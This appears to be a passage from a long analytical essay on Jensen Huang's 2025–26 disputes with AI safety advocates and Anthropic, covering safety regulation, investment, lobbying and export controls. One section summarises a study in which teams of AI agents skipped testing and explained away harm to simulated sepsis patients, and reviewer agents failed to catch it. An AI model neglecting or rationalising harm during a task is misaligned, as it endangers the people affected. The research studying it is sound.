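Huang compared AI with cars, which have become safer over the fifty years he mentioned. American road deaths fell from about 3.4 per 100 million miles driven in 1975 to about 1.2 in 2024. Charles Kahane of the US road safety agency NHTSA estimated in 2015 that vehicle safety technology had saved more than 600,000 American lives since 1960, with seat belts accounting for over half of them.

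The spread of seat belts depended on law as well as technology, however. Nils Bohlin designed the modern three-point belt for Volvo in 1959, and Volvo let its competitors use the design. The American government made carmakers fit belts from 1968, but in the early 1980s only about one in seven Americans wore them. In 1984 New York became the first state to require people to wear a belt. Other states followed, and today about nine in ten Americans do. Airbags also needed a law. General Motors sold cars with them in the mid-1970s but found few buyers, and they became standard only after Congress required them in 1991.

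Some evidence also supports Huang. Traffic deaths per mile driven had been falling for decades before Congress passed the first major federal car safety law in 1966. Carmakers also sold electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, for years before the government required it. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that the new safety rules had saved no lives overall, because drivers who felt protected took more risks. Later researchers have mostly found that this effect is much smaller than he thought.

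Better roads, drink-driving laws and emergency medicine helped too, so nobody can divide the credit exactly. But the seat belt, the device that saved the most lives, needed an inventor to design it and a government to get people to wear it. Huang mentioned only the engineering, in an interview where he complained about people who ask for regulation.

Better-built cars did not reduce the danger in Huang's other example, a driver who uses a car as a missile. Cities have put up bollards to deal with that danger.

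### AIs watching AIs

Huang's prediction that "millions of AIs" might monitor a single AI relies on computing becoming very cheap. But if the monitors and the agent they watch get cheaper at the same rate, a million monitors that each use as much computing as the agent will still cost a million times as much. Huang presumably didn't mean the number literally, and a monitor can be a smaller model that only reads what the agent does, so using several monitors per agent seems realistic.

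It is less clear that several AIs will catch what one would miss. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of agents running on the same model, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In the main experiments, each team's project manager divided the job into eight parts and gave one to each of eight programmers.

One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had 400 patient records to learn from, and the researchers tested the finished program on another 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The researchers asked the agents to catch at least 95% of the cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Meeting both goals was impossible, because catching 27 of the 28 cases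 would cost about $1,445 per patient even if the program discharged everyone else. The agents had to choose between catching more cases and staying within the budget.

Teams tended to make worse choices than single agents. With a preview version of Mythos, the most capable model in the study, the sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for those written by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for the next two most capable models and no more than about 5 for the two weakest.

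The second job suggests that teamwork doesn't always get more dangerous as models improve. The agents had to build a program that recommends 50 news articles, keeping misinformation low while attracting as many views as possible. The gap between teams and single agents was smallest for Mythos, at 3 points, while the other models' teams did 12 to 17 points worse than single agents. Srinivasan and colleagues found no clear trend with capability across the two jobs, so a company couldn't safely predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent.

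They then had another AI read the records of what the agents did. Teams were less likely to test the finished sepsis program on real data, and so less likely to notice that it was missing sick patients. When a team did notice, it was less likely to fix the problem. Agents tended to stick to their own part of the job and ignore the harm, explain it away or treat it as someone else's concern. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and have long observed it in crowds where each bystander assumes somebody else will help.

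On average, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis job. When the researchers controlled for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to about 4 points. But on the news job, these behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one of the five models.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several obvious remedies, including those most like Huang's proposal. They gave every programmer its own reviewer, had the programmers review one another and had the manager review everything. They also told reviewers to look specifically for safety problems in the whole system. None of these measures consistently brought teams up to the level of a single agent. A group chat helped somewhat on the sepsis job with two of the more capable models, but it didn't help reliably overall.

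Making one agent responsible worked best. The manager named one programmer as safety lead, who had to make sure the whole program met the safety goal and could change anyone's work. Before dividing up the job, the manager also wrote a document setting out the safety requirements. Either measure alone gave uneven results, but with both, most teams came close to the single agent or did better. The document seems to have worked by making the agents more cautious, since it did not lead them to test more.

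The researchers also had agents write consulting proposals for ten imaginary clients, whose requests ranged from managing a car plant's waste to getting around sanctions. In the tests with Claude Opus 4.1, an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command raised the teams' scores for ethical conduct above the single agent's.

These results undermine the idea that safety increases with the number of AIs watching. Eight reviewers who each assume that someone else is responsible for the patients may do less good than one who has been told that it is responsible. But the results don't refute Huang. The agents were colleagues trying to finish a job, not full-time monitors watching for an AI that had gone wrong. All the models came from one company, and the researchers compared teams with a single agent, which could make poor choices itself. The remedy was also cheap, which helps Huang's case,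 because one agent with clear responsibility costs far less than a million without it.

### Alarm and investment

Huang's claim that doomers scare people away from investing is hard to reconcile with how much companies are investing. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Fortune reported in October that, for 2026, Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total, up to $740 billion, is about 80% more than the year before. Data centres and the equipment inside them are the main reason for the increase, though not all of the spending is for AI.

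Alphabet spent more cash than its business generated in the third quarter of 2026. Its capital spending was about $51.4 billion and its free cash flow was about -$9.1 billion, negative for the second quarter in a row, according to Huxiu's *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Carbon并登顶Artificial Analysis智能指数，Alphabet三季度自由现金流为负* (2026). Its shares at one point fell by more than 10% after hours, which Huxiu attributed to weak advertising revenue and the worsening cash flow.

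Huang could answer that spending would have grown even faster without the warnings, and no one can rule that out. He might also be thinking of smaller investors, or of start-ups that a nervous government could burden with rules. But he had undercut the argument about a minute before he made it, while talking about energy. He said that doomer messages lead to policies that may affect the industry in some way, "but there's nothing more powerful than demand".

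Huang's claim that 90% of messaging is about doom remains unsupported, and it would be hard to check without deciding what counts as messaging. A newspaper story about job losses, an advertisement for a chatbot and a chief executive's forecast of cures for cancer are all messages about AI, and AI companies pay for many of the positive ones.

More importantly, total spending is a poor measure of safety. Most of the $740 billion goes into computing capacity, which companies can use to test a model for dangerous behaviour or to train a more dangerous one. Huang defines investment in safety broadly, as anything that makes AI more accurate, so nearly all of this money might count. The sums are tiny by comparison if the definition covers only research into controlling AI and preventing catastrophic misuse. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, one of the largest charitable funders in the field, offered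 about $40 million for technical research on AI safety, or about one dollar for every $10,000 of the four companies' capital spending that year.

The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the grants were one round from one funder. AI companies also employ safety researchers and probably spend considerably more on them, but capital spending figures don't show how much. So nobody can say whether safety's share of the money has risen or fallen since Huang's interview. To support his argument, Huang would need to show that the share fell because of the warnings.

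Alarm seems to have raised money for safety in at least a few cases. In January 2015, shortly after researchers signed an open letter about the risks and benefits of AI, Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the letter, for research into keeping AI beneficial. Musk had been calling AI a threat to human existence for months. The sum was small even then, but such work had hardly any other funding.

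A British example is closer to Huang's complaint. In April 2023 the investor Ian Hogarth called for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI" in a Financial Times essay. Two months later the British government put him in charge of a new AI taskforce with £100 million to spend. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, which tests leading models for dangerous abilities. The government had announced the money before it chose Hogarth, and it also hoped to build up Britain's own AI industry, so fear was not the only motive. Still, a well-respected person who warned a government about something very like "god AI" ended up running a body that makes AI safer, whereas Huang says such warnings have the opposite effect.

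Alarm about AI doesn't guarantee money for safety research. In July 2023 OpenAI warned that superintelligence could lead to human extinction, and promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to research on controlling such systems. Jan Leike, who co-led that work, resigned in May 2024 and said his team had been struggling to get enough computing power. By then OpenAI had plenty of investors, but its safety researchers were competing for chips with the people building its next products.

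## Who had a conflict of interest?

Huang and the chief executives he criticised all stood to gain or lose money from government decisions about AI. The two state laws that governors had signed by the time the podcast came out give little support to his suspicion that such executives want rules to "suffocate startups", because neither law places any duty on an ordinary start-up. His suspicion fits Anthropic's support for export controls better, but those controls restrict Nvidia's own sales, so Huang was not a neutral judge of them.

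A person has a conflict of interest when they would profit if others believed them or took their advice. They may still be honest and right. The test for everyone is what they asked governments to do and whether they would have gained from it.

### The quarrel of 2025

Huang had questioned Amodei's motives before the podcast. At the VivaTech trade show in Paris in June 2025, someone asked him about Amodei's forecast that AI could replace half of entry-level office jobs. Nolan quotes Huang as saying that Amodei believes AI is "so scary that only they should do it", so expensive that nobody else should, and capable of putting everybody out of work, "which explains why they should be the only company building it". Huang wanted companies to develop AI openly, not "in a dark room" with only their own word that it was safe.

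Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed only Anthropic could build safe AI. He had asked for a national transparency standard for all AI developers, including his own company.

Amodei responded on 30 July, on a podcast hosted by the journalist Alex Kantrowitz. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that he called the idea that he wanted to control the industry "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard" and said he gets very angry when people call him a doomer. His father died in 2006 of an illness that doctors could then cure about half the time, and three or four years later the cure rate was roughly 95%. Amodei said this had taught him how urgent such problems are, and that he saw AI as the way to solve them. Unlike many people who fit the word "doomer" better than he does, he dismissed as "nonsense" the argument that nobody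 can build AI safely.

Huang's version exaggerates what Amodei had said. Huang offered no quotation to support it, and a company that wanted AI to itself would gain little from a rule that made everyone publish their safety tests. Still, Anthropic's founding argument is that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it's better to have safety-minded developers leading its development. An unsympathetic listener could easily hear that as a claim to special trust.

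Nvidia responded to the July interview by accusing Amodei of "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source". Huang therefore looks a little coy for later telling Gil that he couldn't guess what the doomers had in mind.

### How rules can favour large companies

If complying with a safety law cost $5 million a year, a company with $5 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with $10 million would spend half. Large companies also have the lawyers and contacts to persuade officials to require whatever those companies already do.

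Licences could protect them even more, because a newcomer would need the government's permission to compete. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed licences for the most capable models when he testified to the US Senate in May 2023. Strict liability for misuse would be especially hard on developers of open-weight models, who can't control what people do with the models after release.

So Huang's worry is reasonable in principle. California enacted its law, SB 53, in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December, according to Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Lawmakers then amended the New York act to bring it closer to California's. The table compares the two, using the texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Both define a frontier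 model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties apply to developers of such models whose revenue exceeded $500 million the previous year.

| Type of company | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Builds products on another company's model | No duties | No duties |
| Trains its own models, none above 10^26 operations | No duties | No duties |
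| Trains a frontier model, revenue of $500 million or less | Publish basic facts about each new frontier model; report serious safety incidents within 15 days | The same, but with 72 hours to report incidents |
| Trains a frontier model, revenue above $500 million | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | The same, plus register and pay a share of the regulator's costs; fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

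A start-up that sells a legal or medical tool built on someone else's model has no obligations under either law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms this for New York. A start-up that adapts a very large open-weight model is apparently exempt too, because a company counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, that much computing power. Huang said these companies would suffocate without open models.

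A well-funded start-up could fall in the third row, but its duties would be light. It would have to publish information such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, and a way to contact the company. Any company that can pay for 10^26 operations can afford to do this.

The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* found that only three models initially exceeded California's thresholds, from large companies such as OpenAI and xAI, and concluded that the law would not hold back start-ups.

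The history of these laws also doesn't look much like a plot by large developers against small ones. The California Legislature (2025) lists three advocacy groups as the sources of SB 53: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Anthropic endorsed the bill only shortly before it passed.

Anthropic did have a conflict of interest. California's lawmakers noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, and Amodei says Anthropic was the first to publish such a policy. A law that makes frameworks compulsory therefore requires little extra work from Anthropic. It puts more pressure on large rivals that had done less, and they are the likely losers.

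Industry pressure weakened both laws, and if the industry captured them, it did so mainly in this way. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the state's lawmakers raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits to meet opponents' objections. New York cut its maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The new maximum is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face the fine.

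Huang could reply that two mild laws prove little about future legislation. California's lawmakers wrote that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks, and that the state might then need more legislation.

The computing threshold is also quickly becoming outdated. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Most of the duties in the table don't apply to such models, even when a large company makes them. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definitions. A lower computing threshold would cover more companies, though the revenue test would still exempt small ones from the heaviest duties.

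### Anthropic's leaked bill

Better evidence for Huang's suspicion came nine months after the podcast, when Politico published a confidential AI bill on 16 October 2026 that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress. Under the draft, model evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic said that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

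Anthropic, like other companies, had brought lawmakers a text that suited it in several ways. Regulatory capture can produce weak laws as well as harsh ones, but this bill is poor evidence of a plan to suffocate start-ups. A company with that aim would want licences and slow approvals, whereas the draft made it hard for the government to stop anybody.

Anthropic's draft came close to Huang's position on state laws. In early December 2025, he told members of Congress that AI rules that differ from state to state would hold back progress, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia lobbies White House and wins loosened AI GPU export control*, which cites Reuters.

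In April 2026 Anthropic also opposed a bill that would have benefited it, an Illinois proposal backed by OpenAI to shield AI companies from liability in exchange for transparency. Transformer reported this, and also that the American Innovators Network, a group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, had begun lobbying for a federal transparency law for frontier models after opposing similar bills. Andreessen Horowitz invests in many start-ups and probably wouldn't want to stifle them, though it may have hoped that a mild federal law would replace stricter state ones.

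### Chips for China

Huang's best case against Anthropic concerns export controls. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) reports that in the third quarter of 2025 Anthropic spent $1 million on federal lobbying for the first time, on subjects including export controls and the GAIN AI Act. That bill would have made American chipmakers offer their advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under arms embargoes. Anthropic openly supports what it calls "strong and balanced" export controls.

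On export controls, Anthropic did ask the government to regulate another company, Nvidia. The controls limit Nvidia's sales and deprive Anthropic's Chinese competitors of computing power, and the GAIN AI Act would have given American buyers priority for chips. Anthropic's national security argument may be sound, but the company would profit if Congress accepted it.

Nvidia would profit if Congress rejected the GAIN AI Act, a chip export bill. In the quarter before the podcast, Nvidia took in $57.0 billion, including $51.2 billion from data centres, according to Quiver Quantitative. Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* reported that both Nvidia and the White House opposed the act. News emerged on 3 December 2025 that lawmakers had left it out of the annual defence bill, which Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025)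 called a "massive lobbying win". Huang was in Washington that day and discussed export curbs with Trump. Five days later, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with the government taking a quarter of the proceeds.

Huang probably recorded No Priors about a week after that. He told the hosts he was happy with the administration's export policy, which he called "grounded on national security". He argued that China makes plenty of chips, and that its armed forces can rely on the Chinese company Huawei and are "too smart" to use American technology anyway. He also said he had spent a lot of time on export controls that year, and that he spent a lot of time "educating policymakers". The victory may have been worth less than it sounds, because China also restricted imports of Nvidia's chips.

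Nvidia's lobbying reports show how much this subject mattered to the company. For the first quarter of 2026, Nvidia (2026) reported spending $1.29 million. Apart from the coming year's defence bill, it named only three pieces of legislation, all about chips:

- The Chip Security Act would require ways of checking where exported chips are.
- The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block some sales.
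- The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to chips that foreigners use over the internet.

The $1.29 million also covers lobbying on energy, jobs and defence, so the amount spent on export controls is unknown. Four of the company's five lobbyists had previously worked in government.

Nvidia's earlier lobbying spending was similar. It spent nearly $1 million in the first quarter of 2025, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months* (2025), and $1.44 million in the fourth, according to Quiver Quantitative. A second filing for the fourth quarter, apparently a correction, gave $1.46 million. Nvidia also paid one outside lobbying firm $40,000 for the third quarter (U.S. Senate, 2025) and a different one $120,000 for the fourth (U.S. Senate, 2026).

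These sums are small for Nvidia, whose lobbying in late 2025 cost less than three cents for every $1,000 of revenue in the preceding quarter. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending more, at $1.97 million against Nvidia's $1.25 million, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). But lobbying budgets are a poor measure of Nvidia's influence, because its chief executive can make his case to the president in person.

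### Huang by his own rule

Huang proposed on No Priors that companies shouldn't ask governments to regulate other companies. Slashdot's looser version was that no company should ask for "more regulation" at all. Nvidia didn't violate either version, since it was asking for fewer restrictions on itself.

Huang distrusted these chief executives because "they're advocating for themselves", and Nvidia does the same when it lobbies to sell more of its chips. Its written policy allows it to support political causes that management thinks are in the company's "best interests". This is normal for a large company, but it means Huang can't treat self-interest as a failing that only his opponents have.

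Even his defence of start-ups suits Nvidia. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, while most start-ups have to buy or rent them, usually from Nvidia's range. Having many small customers would make the company less dependent on a few large ones. But in November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, so it might also gain if regulation entrenched the large developers. His concern for start-ups may therefore be less self-serving than his views on China.

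Those views also led Hashim to object, in Transformer in April 2026, that Huang can't claim both that China wants Nvidia's better chips and that China already has plenty of computing power. Huang had come close to the second claim on No Priors, when he said the Chinese military could depend on Huawei.

The two claims can be partly reconciled, since a country might have enough chips to train one very powerful model and still want better chips for everything else. But this doesn't help Huang much, because the extra chips would still speed up Chinese AI. Hashim cites Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, as saying in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Hashim also concedes that it may be wise to sell China chips no better than Huawei's best.

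Both of Huang's claims lead him to conclude that Nvidia should be free to sell in China, whether Chinese chips are good or bad. This is suspicious because people often reason this way when they have settled on the answer first, though they may not notice it.

### What a motive can show

Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Axios in September 2026 for its article *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* that "you can't ignore that he's talking his own book", meaning that Huang promotes what he stands to profit from. But Gordon didn't think the message was merely self-serving, because he considers Huang "genuinely a techno-optimist". He added that Huang would be more credible if he acknowledged other people's fears and explained why they should be less afraid.

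Gordon's opinion is plausible, and Huang's failure to invest early in Anthropic supports it. But Huang can be sincere and still have a conflict of interest. He may believe every argument he makes for data centres, but he will hear many good ones because his company grows as more are built.

A speaker's motive matters most when listeners have to take the speaker's word. Huang's claim that no company believes it is anywhere near god AI was partly about what other executives privately think, which his listeners couldn't check. Amodei asks for similar trust when he describes what Anthropic's unreleased models can do. In both cases it is sensible to look for evidence from someone with less at stake.

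Motives matter much less when the evidence is public. Anyone can count radiologists or read the definition of a frontier developer in SB 53, and what they find doesn't depend on who raised the subject. If Huang is wrong about start-ups, it is because these laws exempt nearly all of them, not because he sells chips. Likewise, Amodei could gain from every law he supports and still be right that AI might cause a catastrophe.

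People are more believable when they say things that could cost them money. Huang's remark that the doomers say many sensible things is an example, and so is Anthropic's opposition to the liability shield. Amodei's warnings about AI are harder to classify because they could frighten away customers or bring stricter rules, but they also advertise how powerful his product is.

Safety groups have a financial interest too, since many depend on donations and frightened donors may give more. An organisation that exists only to prevent an AI catastrophe would also find it awkward to say the danger had passed. Some of the groups' money comes from people in the industry. In April 2026 Public First, a network of political groups that supports pro-safety candidates, disclosed $6.3 million in new funding, some of it from safety researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Transformer. The groups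 on the other side had far more money. Leading the Future, whose backers include OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz, said it and its affiliates had raised $140 million.

People don't always ask for what would benefit them financially, though. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021, so he has a financial interest in its success. In 2023 the institute called on all AI laboratories, including Anthropic, to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months.

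## How did the dispute among AI company leaders develop during 2026?

Both sides took firmer positions over the year. In January, Huang said the doomers made many sensible points, and Amodei said he would prefer a slower pace but thought it very hard to enforce one. By September, Amodei was calling for a slowdown, the heads of OpenAI and xAI had agreed with him, and Huang was saying on television that there was zero chance of the world ending in 2030. The leaders rarely answered one another directly. The other executives mostly spoke independently of Huang or responded to an accusation that many other people had also made, but Huang's September remarks did respond to the calls for a slowdown.

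### January: Davos and Amodei's essay

Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos later in January. Transformer quotes Hassabis as saying it might be good to have "a slightly slower pace than we're currently predicting", so that society could adjust properly. Amodei said he would prefer that too. On another panel, someone asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause in AI development if every company and country joined in, and he answered, "I think so."

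Hassabis and Amodei both said they couldn't slow down alone. Hassabis thought a pause would need international collaboration, and Amodei said it was very hard to get an enforceable agreement "where they slow down and we slow down". In the Transformer article, Shakeel Hashim compared their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company would rather everyone slowed down but loses ground if it does so by itself. This explains how an executive can sincerely warn about AI and keep building it, but it also gives him a convenient excuse for never going first.

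Judging by Transformer's account, Hassabis and Amodei made their Davos remarks independently of Huang. The remarks also don't fit his suspicion very well, because the two were talking about slowing down their own companies, whereas Huang had complained about executives who want governments to restrain others.

Amodei attacked Huang's business at Davos, saying that exporting advanced AI chips to China was like "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". OpenAI sounded more cautious. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, advised midterm candidates that voters "don't believe the accelerationists and don't want to believe the doomers".

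A few days after Davos, Amodei (2026) set out his fears in a long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that nobody knew whether its institutions were mature enough to use it. The dangers quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) include casualties "in the millions or more" and dictatorships that use AI to keep control. Amodei also listed AI companies as a danger, which he admitted was awkward for the head of one. He pointed out that they own huge data centres, understand the models best and could influence tens or hundreds of millions of users. This is hard to reconcile with Huang's claim in 2025 that Amodei thought only Anthropic should build AI.

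In the essay, Amodei also told readers to "avoid doomerism", by which he meant believing that doom is inevitable and, more generally, thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. He thought some of the least sensible people had attracted the most attention in 2023 and 2024. They used language that sounded like religion or science fiction, and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. Huang had complained about a "science fiction narrative" less than three weeks earlier, so the two men agreed about more than their quarrel suggests. But Amodei distinguished these people from others who had thought soberly about the risks for years, while Huang had used the same word for both groups.

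The essay probably wasn't a reply to the podcast. When the essay came out, Amodei said he had been working on it "for a while", according to Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*.

In that article Hashim argued that Amodei's proposals were too timid for his warnings. Amodei wanted transparency laws first, to give lawmakers evidence for stricter rules. He feared that detailed rules written too early would become "safety theater". Hashim accepted that this was sensible in principle but thought there wasn't time. California didn't pass its transparency law until September 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT came out. Amodei expected "powerful AI" within one or two years, so governments would have to pass the stricter rules much faster than they had passed transparency laws.

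Hashim also noted that Anthropic had watered down bills and took money from undemocratic countries while Amodei warned about such countries' power. He worried that this mismatch made it easy to dismiss Amodei as "just another tech CEO crying wolf to shape regulation in his favor". Huang had said something similar on No Priors, although Transformer doesn't mention him. But Hashim wanted Anthropic to push for stronger regulation, while Huang wanted companies to stop asking for it.

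### March to July: Huang's search for a motive

In January Huang told Gil that he couldn't guess what the doomers had in mind, but by March he was suggesting motives. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), he told the technology analyst Ben Thompson that when doomers frighten people, it sometimes "helps them with their fundraising" and sometimes "helps them secure regulatory capture". He said "we now know" about the fundraising but didn't say how we know. He also agreed with Thompson that people sound clever when they make gloomy predictions.

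When Thompson asked Huang what he had learned about Washington, Huang said he was surprised by how deeply the doomers were "integrated" there and how much they had affected policymakers' thinking. He worried that Americans might fail to adopt AI and fall behind, as he thought Europe had in the last industrial revolution after inventing much of the technology. He was also worried by polls showing that AI was becoming less popular in the United States.

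This was a better argument than his claim on No Priors that talk of doom scared away investment. Companies were still investing enormous sums, but people can refuse to use a technology they dislike. Huang still needed to show that the doomers had made AI unpopular, and Mowshowitz thought its unpopularity came mostly from other worries.

Huang also told Stratechery that "genuinely being concerned and warning people" differs from using rhetoric to scare them. The distinction is useful and leaves room for the sensible points he had conceded in January, but he didn't explain how to tell the two apart. Thompson then made it harder to apply by arguing that the public hears only fear or optimism, however many qualifications a speaker adds. If Thompson is right, even a careful warning will frighten people, so anyone who believes the danger is real has to frighten them or keep quiet.

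A few weeks later, Huang was more charitable about the motives of people who warn of an AI apocalypse. *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’* (Ma, 2026) reports that he said in an interview with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, that they are trying to be helpful but that their predictions will backfire. He feared, as he had told Patel in April, that the predictions would put students off software engineering just when the country needed more engineers.

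Huang was harsher about the predictions themselves, calling it "ridiculous" to scare people into thinking that AI would threaten humanity's existence, destroy democracy or eliminate half of entry-level jobs. He said such claims came from "people who are like me, CEOs", who adopt a "God complex" and before long think they know everything. He named nobody, though Ma pointed out that Amodei had made the jobs forecast. Huang also said it was important to advocate guard rails for AI.

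Huang's evidence was all about employment. He estimated that AI had created more than half a million jobs in the last few years, and argued that the world needs a trillion lines of code rather than a fixed billion a day, so cheaper programming should mean more of it. Ma added that data from the hiring site Indeed showed rising demand for software engineers. This is a fair answer to predictions of mass unemployment in software, although overall demand can rise while beginners find it harder to get hired. It is not relevant to whether AI could threaten humanity's existence, an idea Huang had called ridiculous at the same time.

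Amodei, meanwhile, worried that governments were too slow. His June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. He wrote that AI models could barely program four years earlier and now did most of the coding at the leading AI companies. Hashim had raised the same problem about Amodei's own proposals in January. The essay's opening argument is independent of Huang, but it is almost the opposite of his view that officials were listening to the warnings too much.

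Huang repeated his case to Axios in July, at the opening of part of a factory in Fort Worth, Texas, where the Taiwanese company Wistron makes AI systems for Nvidia. He said it was "complete nonsense" that AI would end humanity or destroy half of American jobs. He considered scaring workers and companies away from AI a greater danger. He urged policymakers to consult more than "one or two" chief executives and not to restrict AI over scenarios that hadn't happened.

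He again questioned the motives of companies he did not name, saying that "some of the companies" hoped the government would create regulations "to their advantage". When Axios asked whether he feared the Trump administration might overcorrect, he said yes.

### September: the laboratories ask for a slowdown

Two months later, senior people at the laboratories were openly asking to slow down. On 6 September, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, on alignment, the work of making an AI pursue the aims its developers intend. Pachocki believed that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the companies had shared safety standards, and he wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority.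 Like the remarks at Davos, his statement is weaker for not saying who should slow down first. But Pachocki was describing a technical problem in his own field, so his concern is harder to dismiss as a chief executive's God complex.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic within days. At a Goldman Sachs conference in San Francisco that week, Huang suggested that alarm about AI and cybersecurity could be good for the security business. "What better way to create demand than to create a problem," he said, according to Scribner.

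On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for the industry to improve its models more slowly. "Progress will still seem fast," Amodei wrote, but companies needed time for their safety work to catch up. One of his reasons was how fast AI had advanced since about the summer. He had said in January that a slower pace would be better for the world, but he now said it was necessary.

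The other companies responded quickly. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and Elon Musk of xAI wrote, "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). Some of January's coverage had placed both men in the optimistic camp with Huang. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) counted the four biggest laboratories as endorsing a slower pace within nine hours.

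These statements came before Huang's All-In and CBS interviews, so they could not have been replies to what he said there. The background was Coxon's accusation that the companies were "gambling with our lives", which The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported alongside Amodei's essay. Anthropic had also just disclosed attempts to use its chatbot Claude to create biological weapons.

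Amodei answered the argument made by Huang and others. He wrote that Anthropic had always told the public about AI's risks and supported "well-considered regulation", even when people accused it of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture. He began the essay with AI's benefits, saying he thought it could cure most major diseases in five to ten years and that he had survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He was rejecting the idea that people must choose between optimism and fear. He answered the charge of regulatory capture less fully, since a company can sincerely believe in a rule and still profit from it.

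Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, agreed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race, had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to go public.

A company in the lead has less to fear from a slowdown than companies trying to catch up, so Karpf's observation supports Huang's suspicion better than most of what Huang said. Altman and Musk, however, agreed to the idea although their companies were behind. They may have hoped that a slower race would give them time to catch up, but they would hardly have wanted to preserve Anthropic's lead.

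### Trump's telephone call

Huang answered two days later, on 14 September, at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles. Trump phoned while Huang was on stage, and Huang put him on speakerphone. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump phoned Jensen Huang onstage at the All-In Summit*, reports that Trump began by teasing Huang for being able to design the world's most complex chip but not work the speaker.

Trump then told the audience that neither robots nor AI would take over and that "the whole thing is a hoax". He said opposition to AI helped people who did not want America to succeed, who might be "political people" or China. Huang replied, "We're not going to let that happen, sir."

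Trump's worry about China is partly reasonable. If only American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would gain ground, and Amodei had admitted in January that a mutual agreement would be very hard to enforce. But a warning can be true even if it helps China, and calling it a hoax implies that the people giving it know it is false.

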